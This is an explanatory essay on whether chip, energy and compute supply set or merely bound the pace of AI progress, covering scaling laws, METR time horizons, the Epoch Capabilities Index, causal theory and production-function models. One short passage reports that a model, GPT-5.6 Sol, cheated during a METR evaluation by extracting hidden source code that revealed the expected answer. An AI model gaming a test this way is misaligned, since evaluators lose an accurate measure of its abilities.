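# Do compute, energy and chip supply determine the pace of AI progress, or only bound it?

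## What compute, chips and electricity contribute to AI systems

Compute is the computation used to build or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters using large amounts of data until the network does its task well. This takes a very large number of operations, and so does every later use of the network. Specialised chips, powered by electricity, carry out these operations.

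AI systems need compute, chips and electricity, along with data and skilled staff. Researchers disagree about whether the supply of chips and electricity determines how fast AI improves, or only sets a maximum speed, with the actual speed depending on methods, research labour and company decisions.

### From chip design to the power supply

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the four largest designers of AI chips, which are processors laid out to do many multiplications at once. A better design yields more operations per second from the same silicon and power. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, with outside firms doing part of the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, lists Broadcom as Google's long-running partner, and Marvell and Alchip as partners of Amazon's chip unit.

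Fabrication turns the design into silicon. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about 90 per cent of the world's advanced fabrication. Its factories etch billions of microscopic switches onto silicon wafers and cut the wafers into logic dies, the parts of a chip that do the arithmetic. Current AI chips use manufacturing generations labelled 3 to 5 nanometres. Lower numbers mean newer generations, which fit more switches into the same area.

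A logic die can only work on data that reaches it in time, so stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips sit right beside it and feed it quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the two. The usual type for AI chips is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which mounts logic dies and memory stacks on one shared base with very dense wiring. Conventional packaging cannot reach the density that AI chips need, as Epoch AI explains. The whole sequence takes months, with fabrication of the logic die about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before.

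A finished chip needs all three components, but some are much scarcer than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phone and computer processors. Epoch concludes that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks in AI chip production that year. It based its estimates on company revenues and assumed prices because chip firms do not publish unit sales. Errors in these inputs could shift the percentages but are unlikely to close such a wide gap.

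Data centres turn chips into usable compute by linking thousands of them through fast networks, so that all of them can work on one model, and by supplying power and cooling. The power depends on an industry that expands at its own pace. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, who formerly led compute research at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, describes AI firms asking for several times more gas turbines from manufacturers whose market had been flat for a decade. The article also cites a July 2025 white paper by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which projected that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, by 2028 to keep its lead. Anthropic buys a lot of compute and would gain from a generous build-out, so its forecast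 is not neutral.

The compute that a data centre delivers to a task is a product of four quantities:

C = N × s × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each in operations per second, u the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, and t the running time in seconds. Chip design and fabrication raise s. Memory and networks strongly affect u, because chips do no arithmetic while they wait for data. Electricity limits how many of the N chips can run at once.

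Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert mixed stocks into H100-equivalents instead of just counting chips. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips, which Epoch AI's *AI scaling* counts as 2 million H100-equivalents.

### Training, experiments and inference

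Training compute is the amount of computation used to produce one model. A leading model can require tens of thousands of processors running for weeks or months, according to Scientific American. For example, 50,000 chips as fast as an H100, working at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 100 days, would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP).

Before that run begins, researchers have to find out which methods work. Experimental compute covers these trials, including small models that test a change to the training recipe and the many attempts that fail. Heim prefers to separate compute for research and development from compute for serving customers, and he cites recent reports that roughly 60 per cent went to the former. That share includes final training runs as well as experiments, so it does not show how much went to experiments alone.

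Inference compute runs the finished model. If research and development takes about 60 per cent of compute, serving customers takes about 40. Customers' demand for compute depends on how many people use the model and how heavily. Heim calculates that if ten times as many people each used AI ten times as heavily, they would need close to a hundred times the compute. Developers also run their own models to help with research, so some inference belongs to research and development.

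All three uses draw on the same stock of chips. Customers felt the shortage in March 2026, when some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that three of the best-known developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025.

### Scaling laws

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Its loss is a number that expresses how far its predictions are from the real text. A scaling law is a regularity that researchers have found in this number: loss falls predictably as training compute rises. The usual form is a power law,

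L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and E the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Researchers fit the constants A and α to the results of smaller training runs. If α were 0.05, ten times more compute would leave about 89 per cent of the removable loss, and the next tenfold increase would leave 89 per cent of that. Each step brings a similar proportional gain at ten times the cost of the step before.

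Scaling laws let a developer estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe these laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and note examples in which simple ones break down. A fitted curve also applies to only one way of training, and a better method produces another curve, with lower loss for the same compute. Loss is not the same thing as ability, so a developer can't tell from a forecast of loss when a model will be able to repair a faulty program or prove a theorem. Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of compute easier to forecast than its translation into capabilities.

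### The time horizon

Studying the pace of AI progress therefore requires direct measures of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

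METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. The AI model then makes six independent attempts at each task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write it is

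p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length for a human, h the 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. At t = h the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter; with β = 1 it is a quarter of h.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long a model works alone. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being half on each one. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, and an employee who knows the code would often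 need less time.

The 2025 paper reported a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, with horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019 and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's earlier plot at four months. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to that plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Estimating the 50% point well requires enough tasks that the model often fails.

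Cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. METR (2026) reported in its summary of a predeployment evaluation that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says some capabilities are still improving exponentially, while models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

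The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human completion times as exact, although some are based on few attempts or on estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well.

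It is less certain that the trend carries over to ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, he finds horizons of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's tasks is about 4 hours. Part of the gap depends on whose working time is used to measure the tasks, because an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's generally skilled programmer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the benchmark overstates how fast the horizon for ordinary research work is growing, as well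 as how long it is.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and models reach the top of it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can track progress for longer because it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Some models have taken several of these benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses the overlaps to work out which benchmarks are harder and to compare old and new models that never took the same test. A model earns a higher ECI by doing better on harder benchmarks.

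An ECI value is hard to interpret on its own, so Epoch AI also fits a logistic curve for each benchmark to convert the value into an expected score. A few points can correspond to a large difference in scores, as with two small models from August 2025. GPT-5 nano, at its high setting, has an ECI of about 139 and solved 8 per cent of the private problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has an ECI of about 142 and solved 19 per cent.

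The two measures move together. According to Naam, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. Some of the longest reported horizons are converted from index scores. For example, Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's in-house version of the index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, without a direct measurement on tasks of that length.

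ECI scores have risen steadily for years. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports this estimate among the findings of an 11-week METR investigation, published on 5 November 2026.

### Compute and capability over the past decade

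The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, according to figures collected by Genewein and colleagues. AI systems became more capable over the same period, and Epoch AI says that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance.

Algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little training compute a given capability requires, also improved, by roughly a factor of three a year on the more cautious estimates in the same report. The money that bought chips also paid for researchers. Progress can also increase the supply of compute, because a more capable model attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the next data centre.

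These causes are hard to separate in Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR's investigators were confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause it, and by October 2026 they attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam reports, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The two findings are partly compatible, because METR's statement about compute concerns training, and a developer can also spend more on experiments and on running its own models. METR published the study with heavy redactions, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

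Compute and AI capability have risen together for more than ten years, but this alone does not show whether compute set the pace of capability gains. Better methods or larger budgets could have set it while compute grew alongside, or advances in capability could have attracted the money for more compute.

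## What it means for an input to determine the pace, and what it means to bound it

People who write that compute drives AI progress may mean any of four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The weakest claim, the necessity claim, is that AI progress requires compute. Only an AI system that worked without any computation could refute it, so nearly everyone in the dispute accepts it. It implies very little about the pace, because progress also requires data, methods and staff. Some people use the same words to mean that progress requires compute to keep growing. This stronger claim would be false if the world's stock of AI chips stayed flat for several years and capability kept rising.

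Under the ceiling claim, the compute available at a given date sets a maximum on capability, however well developers use the methods known by then. To make this testable, an analyst has to name the maximum in advance, for example by predicting that no system trained with less than 10^26 FLOP before 2028 will have a 50% time horizon above 100 hours. A single counterexample would refute that prediction, but systems with much shorter time horizons would not, because the ceiling claim doesn't imply that developers will get close to the maximum.

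According to the proportionality claim, faster growth in compute causes proportionally faster progress, so halving compute growth would halve the pace if nothing else interfered. The claim would be refuted if compute growth changed a lot while staff and funding stayed about the same, and the pace barely moved. Strict proportionality is hard to satisfy. Suppose compute and better methods each contribute half of a year's progress. If compute growth doubled while methods improved at their old rate, the pace would rise by only half. For the pace to double, methods would have to improve faster too, perhaps because researchers could run more experiments.

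The strongest claim, the fixed-path claim, is that the path of compute determines the path of capability to within, say, six months either way. It would be false if two developers with similar compute histories had models two years apart in capability, or if the pace of progress changed lastingly without a change in compute. Better methods can still matter a great deal under this claim, as long as compute determines how quickly researchers find them.

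Under the necessity and ceiling claims, compute is a bound, a limit that progress can't exceed but may fall short of. Under the fixed-path claim, it is a determinant, an input whose changes produce predictable changes in the pace, while other causes have little effect. Compute could also have an intermediate role, reliably affecting the pace alongside several other causes.

### Compute as one part of a sufficient set

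A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. Many ordinary causes are neither. *Causes and Conditions*, by the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965), gives the example of experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also required flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. The short circuit and these other conditions were together enough to start a fire, and the others would not have started it without the short circuit.

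Mackie calls a cause of this kind an inus condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, A is an inus condition of a result P if P occurs exactly when

(A and X) or Z

is true, and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the conditions that work together with A, and Z for all the other ways of getting the result.

An increase in compute fits this pattern. Suppose a developer trains its next model with ten times the compute and gets a much better model. The extra compute produced the gain together with a method that works at that size, enough data, and engineers who could keep the run going. Those other conditions would not have produced the gain without the extra compute, but a better method on the old chips might have. The extra compute caused this improvement, but it doesn't follow that every improvement of that size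 needs extra compute. *Some* compute, however, is part of every sufficient set, which Mackie's account allows because an inus condition can also be necessary.

The answer to a causal question also depends on which cases it compares. In Mackie's example, the influenza virus explains why some people in the general population fall ill and others don't. Among people already exposed to the virus, something else must explain the difference. Likewise, chips are a large part of why AI systems exist in 2026 and did not exist in 1926. But the dispute over pace is about differences between years and between developers that all have chips, so showing that chips are necessary cannot settle it.

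Mackie extends his account to causes and effects that come in amounts, as compute and capability do. The total cause of an effect is the complete set of factors on which its size depends, and each factor is a partial cause. To identify a partial cause, an investigator only has to vary one factor, hold the other relevant ones constant, and see the effect change. Identifying the total cause requires finding every factor, and predicting the effect also requires the formula that connects them to it. Under the proportionality claim, compute is a partial cause of a stated strength, while under the fixed-path claim it is almost the total cause. Evidence that compute matters is therefore much easier to get than evidence for the fixed-path claim.

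Explaining a past gain is also easier than predicting the next one. Mackie points out that people can know that one event caused another without knowing all the conditions that contributed. Engineers may be right that a larger training run produced last year's gain but still be unable to promise that the next run will produce another, because one of those unknown conditions may be missing.

### Changing compute while other causes stay put

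One way to find out whether compute causes faster progress is to change the amount of compute and see whether the pace changes. The change must be what philosophers call an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as a change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor.

The entry lists four conditions, applied here to compute. First, the intervention alone must determine how fast compute grows, replacing companies' usual reasons for buying chips. Second, it must affect progress only through compute, so a gift of chips that also attracted better researchers would not qualify. Third, nothing that caused the intervention may affect progress by another route. A data centre fails this condition if investors paid for it because they had seen a promising new method. Fourth, other causes of progress must stay the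 same unless the change in compute alters them.

The exception in the last condition greatly affects how much progress is attributed to compute. If researchers use additional chips for experiments and discover a better training method, the method results from the compute and counts towards its effect. An investigator who held methods fixed would measure only the gain from larger training runs. Two people can therefore disagree about how much compute contributes because they are measuring different quantities.

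Scaling-law experiments come close to a proper intervention, because researchers vary the training compute and keep the method the same. But because the method is fixed, these experiments can't measure how quickly new methods would arrive with more or less compute.

A direct test of whether an input determines the pace would have to take place inside a company. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI developers randomly assign different amounts of research labour and experimental compute to their teams, but note that this would be expensive. Using AI systems in place of the human researchers would cost less. Developers could spend even less by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both, but the answers would be informed guesses rather than experimental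 results. Shortages and export restrictions also change how much compute developers have, but they usually change other things too.

Even a clean intervention shows an input's effect only in the circumstances where it took place. Doubling the number of chips may help a company whose researchers are waiting for them but do nothing for one with chips to spare.

### How output depends on two inputs

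Economists describe such differences with production functions, which are formulas for the most output that given quantities of inputs can produce. Here Y is the output of AI research, measured as the pace of progress, K is compute and L is research labour.

The fixed-proportions function is

Y = min(aK, bL)

where a and b are the output that each unit of compute or labour can support. Each researcher needs a set amount of compute, and anything beyond it sits idle. The scarcer input decides the output.

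The Cobb-Douglas function is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. One per cent more compute always raises output by about α per cent, however much compute there is already. With enough extra labour, a developer can make up for any shortage of compute short of having none.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function covers both of these and the cases between them:

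Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ is at most 1 and sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity is roughly the percentage by which a cost-minimising developer raises its ratio of compute to labour when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the function approaches Cobb-Douglas, which has an elasticity of 1. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity approaches 0 and the function approaches fixed proportions. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could speed up its own development without more hardware, cites an elasticity estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4.

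Two imaginary laboratories show how much the choice of function matters. The first is short of chips, with 100 units of compute and 200 researchers. The second is short of people, with 200 units of compute and 100 researchers. Let a, b and A equal 1 and α equal one half. For the CES function, let ρ = −1, which simplifies the formula to 2KL/(K + L). Both laboratories then double their compute.

| Production function | Output of the laboratory short of chips | Output of the laboratory short of people |
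|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 100 → 200 (+100%) | 100 → 100 (no change) |
| CES with ρ = −1 | 133 → 200 (+50%) | 133 → 160 (+20%) |
| Cobb-Douglas | 141 → 200 (+41%) | 141 → 200 (+41%) |

If inputs must be used in fixed proportions, doubling one input can double output, raise it by less or leave it unchanged, depending entirely on which input is scarce. In a Cobb-Douglas production function, doubling an input raises output by the same percentage however scarce that input is.

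The survey of managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose could help to distinguish these cases. The useful questions are those about doubling compute alone and researchers alone, because doubling both inputs doubles output under all three functions. Under fixed proportions, the manager of the laboratory short of chips would expect twice the output from twice the compute and no gain from twice the researchers. With ρ = −1, the manager would expect a gain of 50 per cent from doubling compute and 20 per cent from doubling researchers. With Cobb-Douglas, the expected gain would be 41 per cent in either case.

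A negative ρ also implies a ceiling on output. With ρ = −1, the laboratory short of people can buy any number of chips, and its output will approach 200 but never pass it. Under Cobb-Douglas, output has no such limit. Forethought applies the formula to AI research with a fixed stock of chips, where the height of the ceiling depends heavily on ρ.

The value of ρ can depend on how much time there is to adjust. Forethought reports that studies over longer periods tend to find higher values. It cites a possible explanation from the economist Charles Jones, which is that firms have no good way to use a sudden increase in labour in the short run, but later invent production processes that suit it. A laboratory with many new researchers and no new chips might at first leave them waiting for experiments, then learn to get the same information from smaller ones. Limited compute could therefore slow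 research severely over a year but much less over a decade.

Forethought also questions whether AI research is like a chain with a weakest link. The same advance may be reachable by several routes, such as experiments that need less compute, better software around an existing model, or new training data. If any one of them is enough, a shortage of compute stops progress only when it blocks them all. These routes are alternative sufficient sets in Mackie's sense, and a production function fitted to only one of them would overstate the need for compute.

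### Elasticity and binding constraints

The elasticity of output with respect to compute is the percentage change in output that a 1 per cent change in compute causes while the other inputs stay fixed:

ε = ∂log Y / ∂log K

The elasticity of progress with respect to compute differs from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Before the two laboratories double their compute, the elasticity with respect to compute under fixed proportions is 1 for the laboratory short of chips and 0 for the one short of people. It is two thirds and one third under the CES function with ρ = −1, and one half for both under Cobb-Douglas. Under the CES function, doubling compute lowers the first laboratory's elasticity from two thirds to one half. An elasticity measured during a chip shortage may therefore be too high once the shortage ends.

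A constraint is binding if relaxing it would raise output. If a data centre has 1,000 chips but only enough electricity for 600, electricity is the binding constraint, and more chips would add nothing. Increasing the electricity supply by half would bring 900 chips into use. Once there is power for all 1,000, more electricity has no effect and the number of chips becomes the binding constraint. Sometimes two limits coincide. If research needs one researcher for each unit of compute, and a lab has 200 of each, adding only researchers or only compute has no effect. If hiring more researchers failed to speed up the work, that would not prove that compute was the only thing missing.

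Chips and electricity are used in close to fixed proportions, because electricity can't replace chips. It is less clear how well researchers and compute can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this for AI research from changes in the relative prices of the two inputs, and describe its findings as inconclusive.

A firm's spending is indirect evidence of elasticities. If the firm minimises its costs, and doubling all inputs doubles output, the elasticity of each input equals its share of spending. A developer that spends half its research budget on experimental compute would then get about 0.5 per cent more research effort from 1 per cent more experimental compute. But the firm may misjudge how useful each input is, and its spending would then reflect its beliefs rather than the true elasticities.

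Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute at about 6.5, a figure they take from work by Epoch AI. They define capability as e^ECI, the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so 1 per cent more training compute adds about 0.065 points to the index and a doubling adds about 4.5. The figure looks large only because of the exponential scale, and another measure of capability would give a different elasticity. Anyone who claims that progress is proportional to compute therefore has to say how they measure progress.

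### Levels, predictors and limits

On the figures above, a tenfold increase in training compute raises the index by about 15 points. If training compute then stays at the new level, models remain better than before, but any further progress has to come from other sources. Training compute contributes a steady number of points each year only if it keeps multiplying.

Experimental compute works differently, because even a constant amount allows a steady flow of trials and so affects how fast methods improve. The results may still slow down as good ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady growth took ever more research effort. They also derive what happens when algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate:

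g_A = r × (s_L × g_L + s_E × g_E + s_I × g_I)

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and the other growth rates are those of research labour (L), experimental compute (E) and the inference compute used for research (I). Each s is an input's share of research spending, and r is the return to research effort. If experimental compute is half of research spending, raising its growth rate by one percentage point raises efficiency growth by r/2 points. This is a weaker form of the proportionality claim, because faster compute growth has a predictable effect but efficiency growth doubles only if total research effort grows twice as fast.

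Another common mistake is to treat a good predictor as a cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, P(storm | x) is the probability of a storm given that the barometer reads x, and P(storm | do(x)) is the probability given that someone has set it to x. The two differ whenever the reading and the storm share a cause.

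Company budgets could cause chip purchases and AI progress to rise together, since the same money pays for chips and researchers. Even if compute had no effect of its own, a forecaster could predict progress from chip purchases as long as companies divided their budgets in the same way. In that case, progress would continue even if a government restricted chips, because developers could spend the money on more researchers. Experiments on scaling laws make it almost certain that compute has some effect of its own, but the correlation between chip purchases and progress may overstate it. Compute could also be a powerful cause of progress but a poor predictor of it, if methods improved in unpredictable jumps.

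The third confusion is between a limit that exists and a limit that developers have reached. Every developer has a finite number of chips, so a limit always exists. Showing that a developer has reached it requires evidence that more compute would speed up progress, such as researchers regularly waiting for chips or progress speeding up after new chips arrive. High demand for chips is weaker evidence. When heavy users of Claude ran into usage limits in March 2026, compute was limiting Anthropic's service to customers, but this alone doesn't show that its research was short of compute, because a developer decides how to divide its chips between research and customers.

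A limit may also start to bind only much later. In a note it calls rough, Forethought judges that if ρ is only slightly below zero, a fixed stock of chips might have little effect on AI research until research labour, including work by AI systems, had grown by several orders of magnitude.

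## The view that growth in compute sets the pace

Some researchers argue that AI progress speeds up and slows down in proportion to growth in compute. They accept that better methods matter, but argue that compute also determines how quickly methods improve, because researchers find better ones by running experiments that need compute.

### From *The Bitter Lesson* to compute-based forecasts

In *The Bitter Lesson*, an influential argument for putting compute first, Sutton (2019), a founder of the field of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use ever more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed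 the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is that computation gets exponentially cheaper. Researchers who build human knowledge into their systems get quick results. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation is available, and methods that can use it overtake theirs.

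Sutton's argument explains which methods win over decades but gives no rate at which AI improves. His Go example suggests that methods can lag behind compute. He says researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, so a better choice of method might have produced strong Go programs sooner on the same chips.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used compute to forecast when AI could transform the economy. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much training compute such AI would need, mostly by comparison with the computation a human brain performs. She then projected hardware prices, budgets and algorithmic efficiency to find when a developer could afford it. Her median estimate was around 2050. Her colleague Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 with *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. In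 his model, AI systems gradually take over research work, which speeds up progress in both chips and algorithms.

Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. They predicted when compute would cross an assumed threshold, at a time when there was no long-running measure of general capability to compare it with. METR published one, its time horizon, in 2025.

In a more recent calculation, Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times in compute per dollar, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, and round the result down. At that rate, capability could grow exponentially, or only linearly if returns diminish.

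### A model in which progress is proportional to compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) start from the observation that METR's 50% time horizon and OpenAI's research and development compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, at nearly the same rate. They estimated the compute by converting OpenAI's spending into FLOP, which required some guesswork about which chips the company used and how fully it used them.

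Their first equation describes what a developer gets from a training run:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function.

The second equation describes how methods improve, using a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much more experimental compute speeds up the discovery of better methods. A larger β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

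g_A = k × E^λ / A^β

Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If algorithms improve very quickly, the denominator outgrows the numerator and their growth slows down. If they improve slowly, the numerator outgrows the denominator and their growth speeds up. Growth therefore settles where the two keep pace:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at recent rates of compute growth, half of any gap from this steady state closes within months. With their value of 0.95 for λ/β, fourfold annual growth in experimental compute makes algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient each year. In this model, algorithmic progress is mostly a delayed effect of compute growth.

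The time horizon then grows at

g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A) = ε × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E)

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, with the method held fixed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times more training compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

If developers also divide their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both parts grow at the same rate as the total, g_R. The formula becomes

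g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

Both growth rates were roughly constant from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant too. This makes F a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of research compute will halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

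Researchers can test whether ε is constant by plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute for models that differ only in training compute. If ε is constant, the graph should be a straight line, with the same slope for every method.

Whitfill and colleagues looked for this in two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same method. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The common slope explained about 91 per cent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

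The line levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained its Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text, which left the largest with little data for its size. The researchers corrected for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, according to a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters and the amount of data. R² rose to 0.949, but some levelling remained.

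The line stays impressively straight over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families. It also tests only the first equation, because the method stays the same within each family. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that other models with a constant ε would fit equally well.

They also used ε to estimate that algorithmic efficiency had improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year, close to an earlier estimate from language models. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the agreement is weak support.

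### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Given this proportionality, any forecast of compute also gives a forecast of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its usual rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

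The model then predicts a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At an 80% success rate, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. This delay is longer because AI systems reach that level later, so more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth slows.

The delays would be longer if the levelling-off is real. When the researchers let ε fall as compute grows, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

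The forecast depends on one company's plans at one date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 compute budget, so spending was still growing fast a year after the forecast. This neither confirms nor refutes the predicted delay, which depends on a slowdown starting around 2028.

### Assumptions behind the result

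The two historical trends can't establish proportionality by themselves. OpenAI's staff also grew, about 1.6-fold a year, and the data include no change in the rate of compute growth, so researchers can't observe what effect such a change would have. The causal claim depends on the second equation, which assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out software-only acceleration. They consider it plausible that compute, rather than research labour, is the main bottleneck, and they chose the assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. But anyone who expects AI systems to speed up research on a fixed stock of chips would reject the equation, so the result is not evidence against their view.

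An appendix adds human researchers in a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour a weight of about two thirds and experimental compute about one third. Halving compute growth then reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The change is small because training compute still has its full direct effect and OpenAI's staff grew much more slowly than its chips. The appendix doesn't include work by AI systems, which could grow far faster than a human workforce.

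### The acceleration since 2024

If the pace of progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute, then whenever progress speeds up, compute growth must have sped up by the same factor. The years since 2024 provide a test of this.

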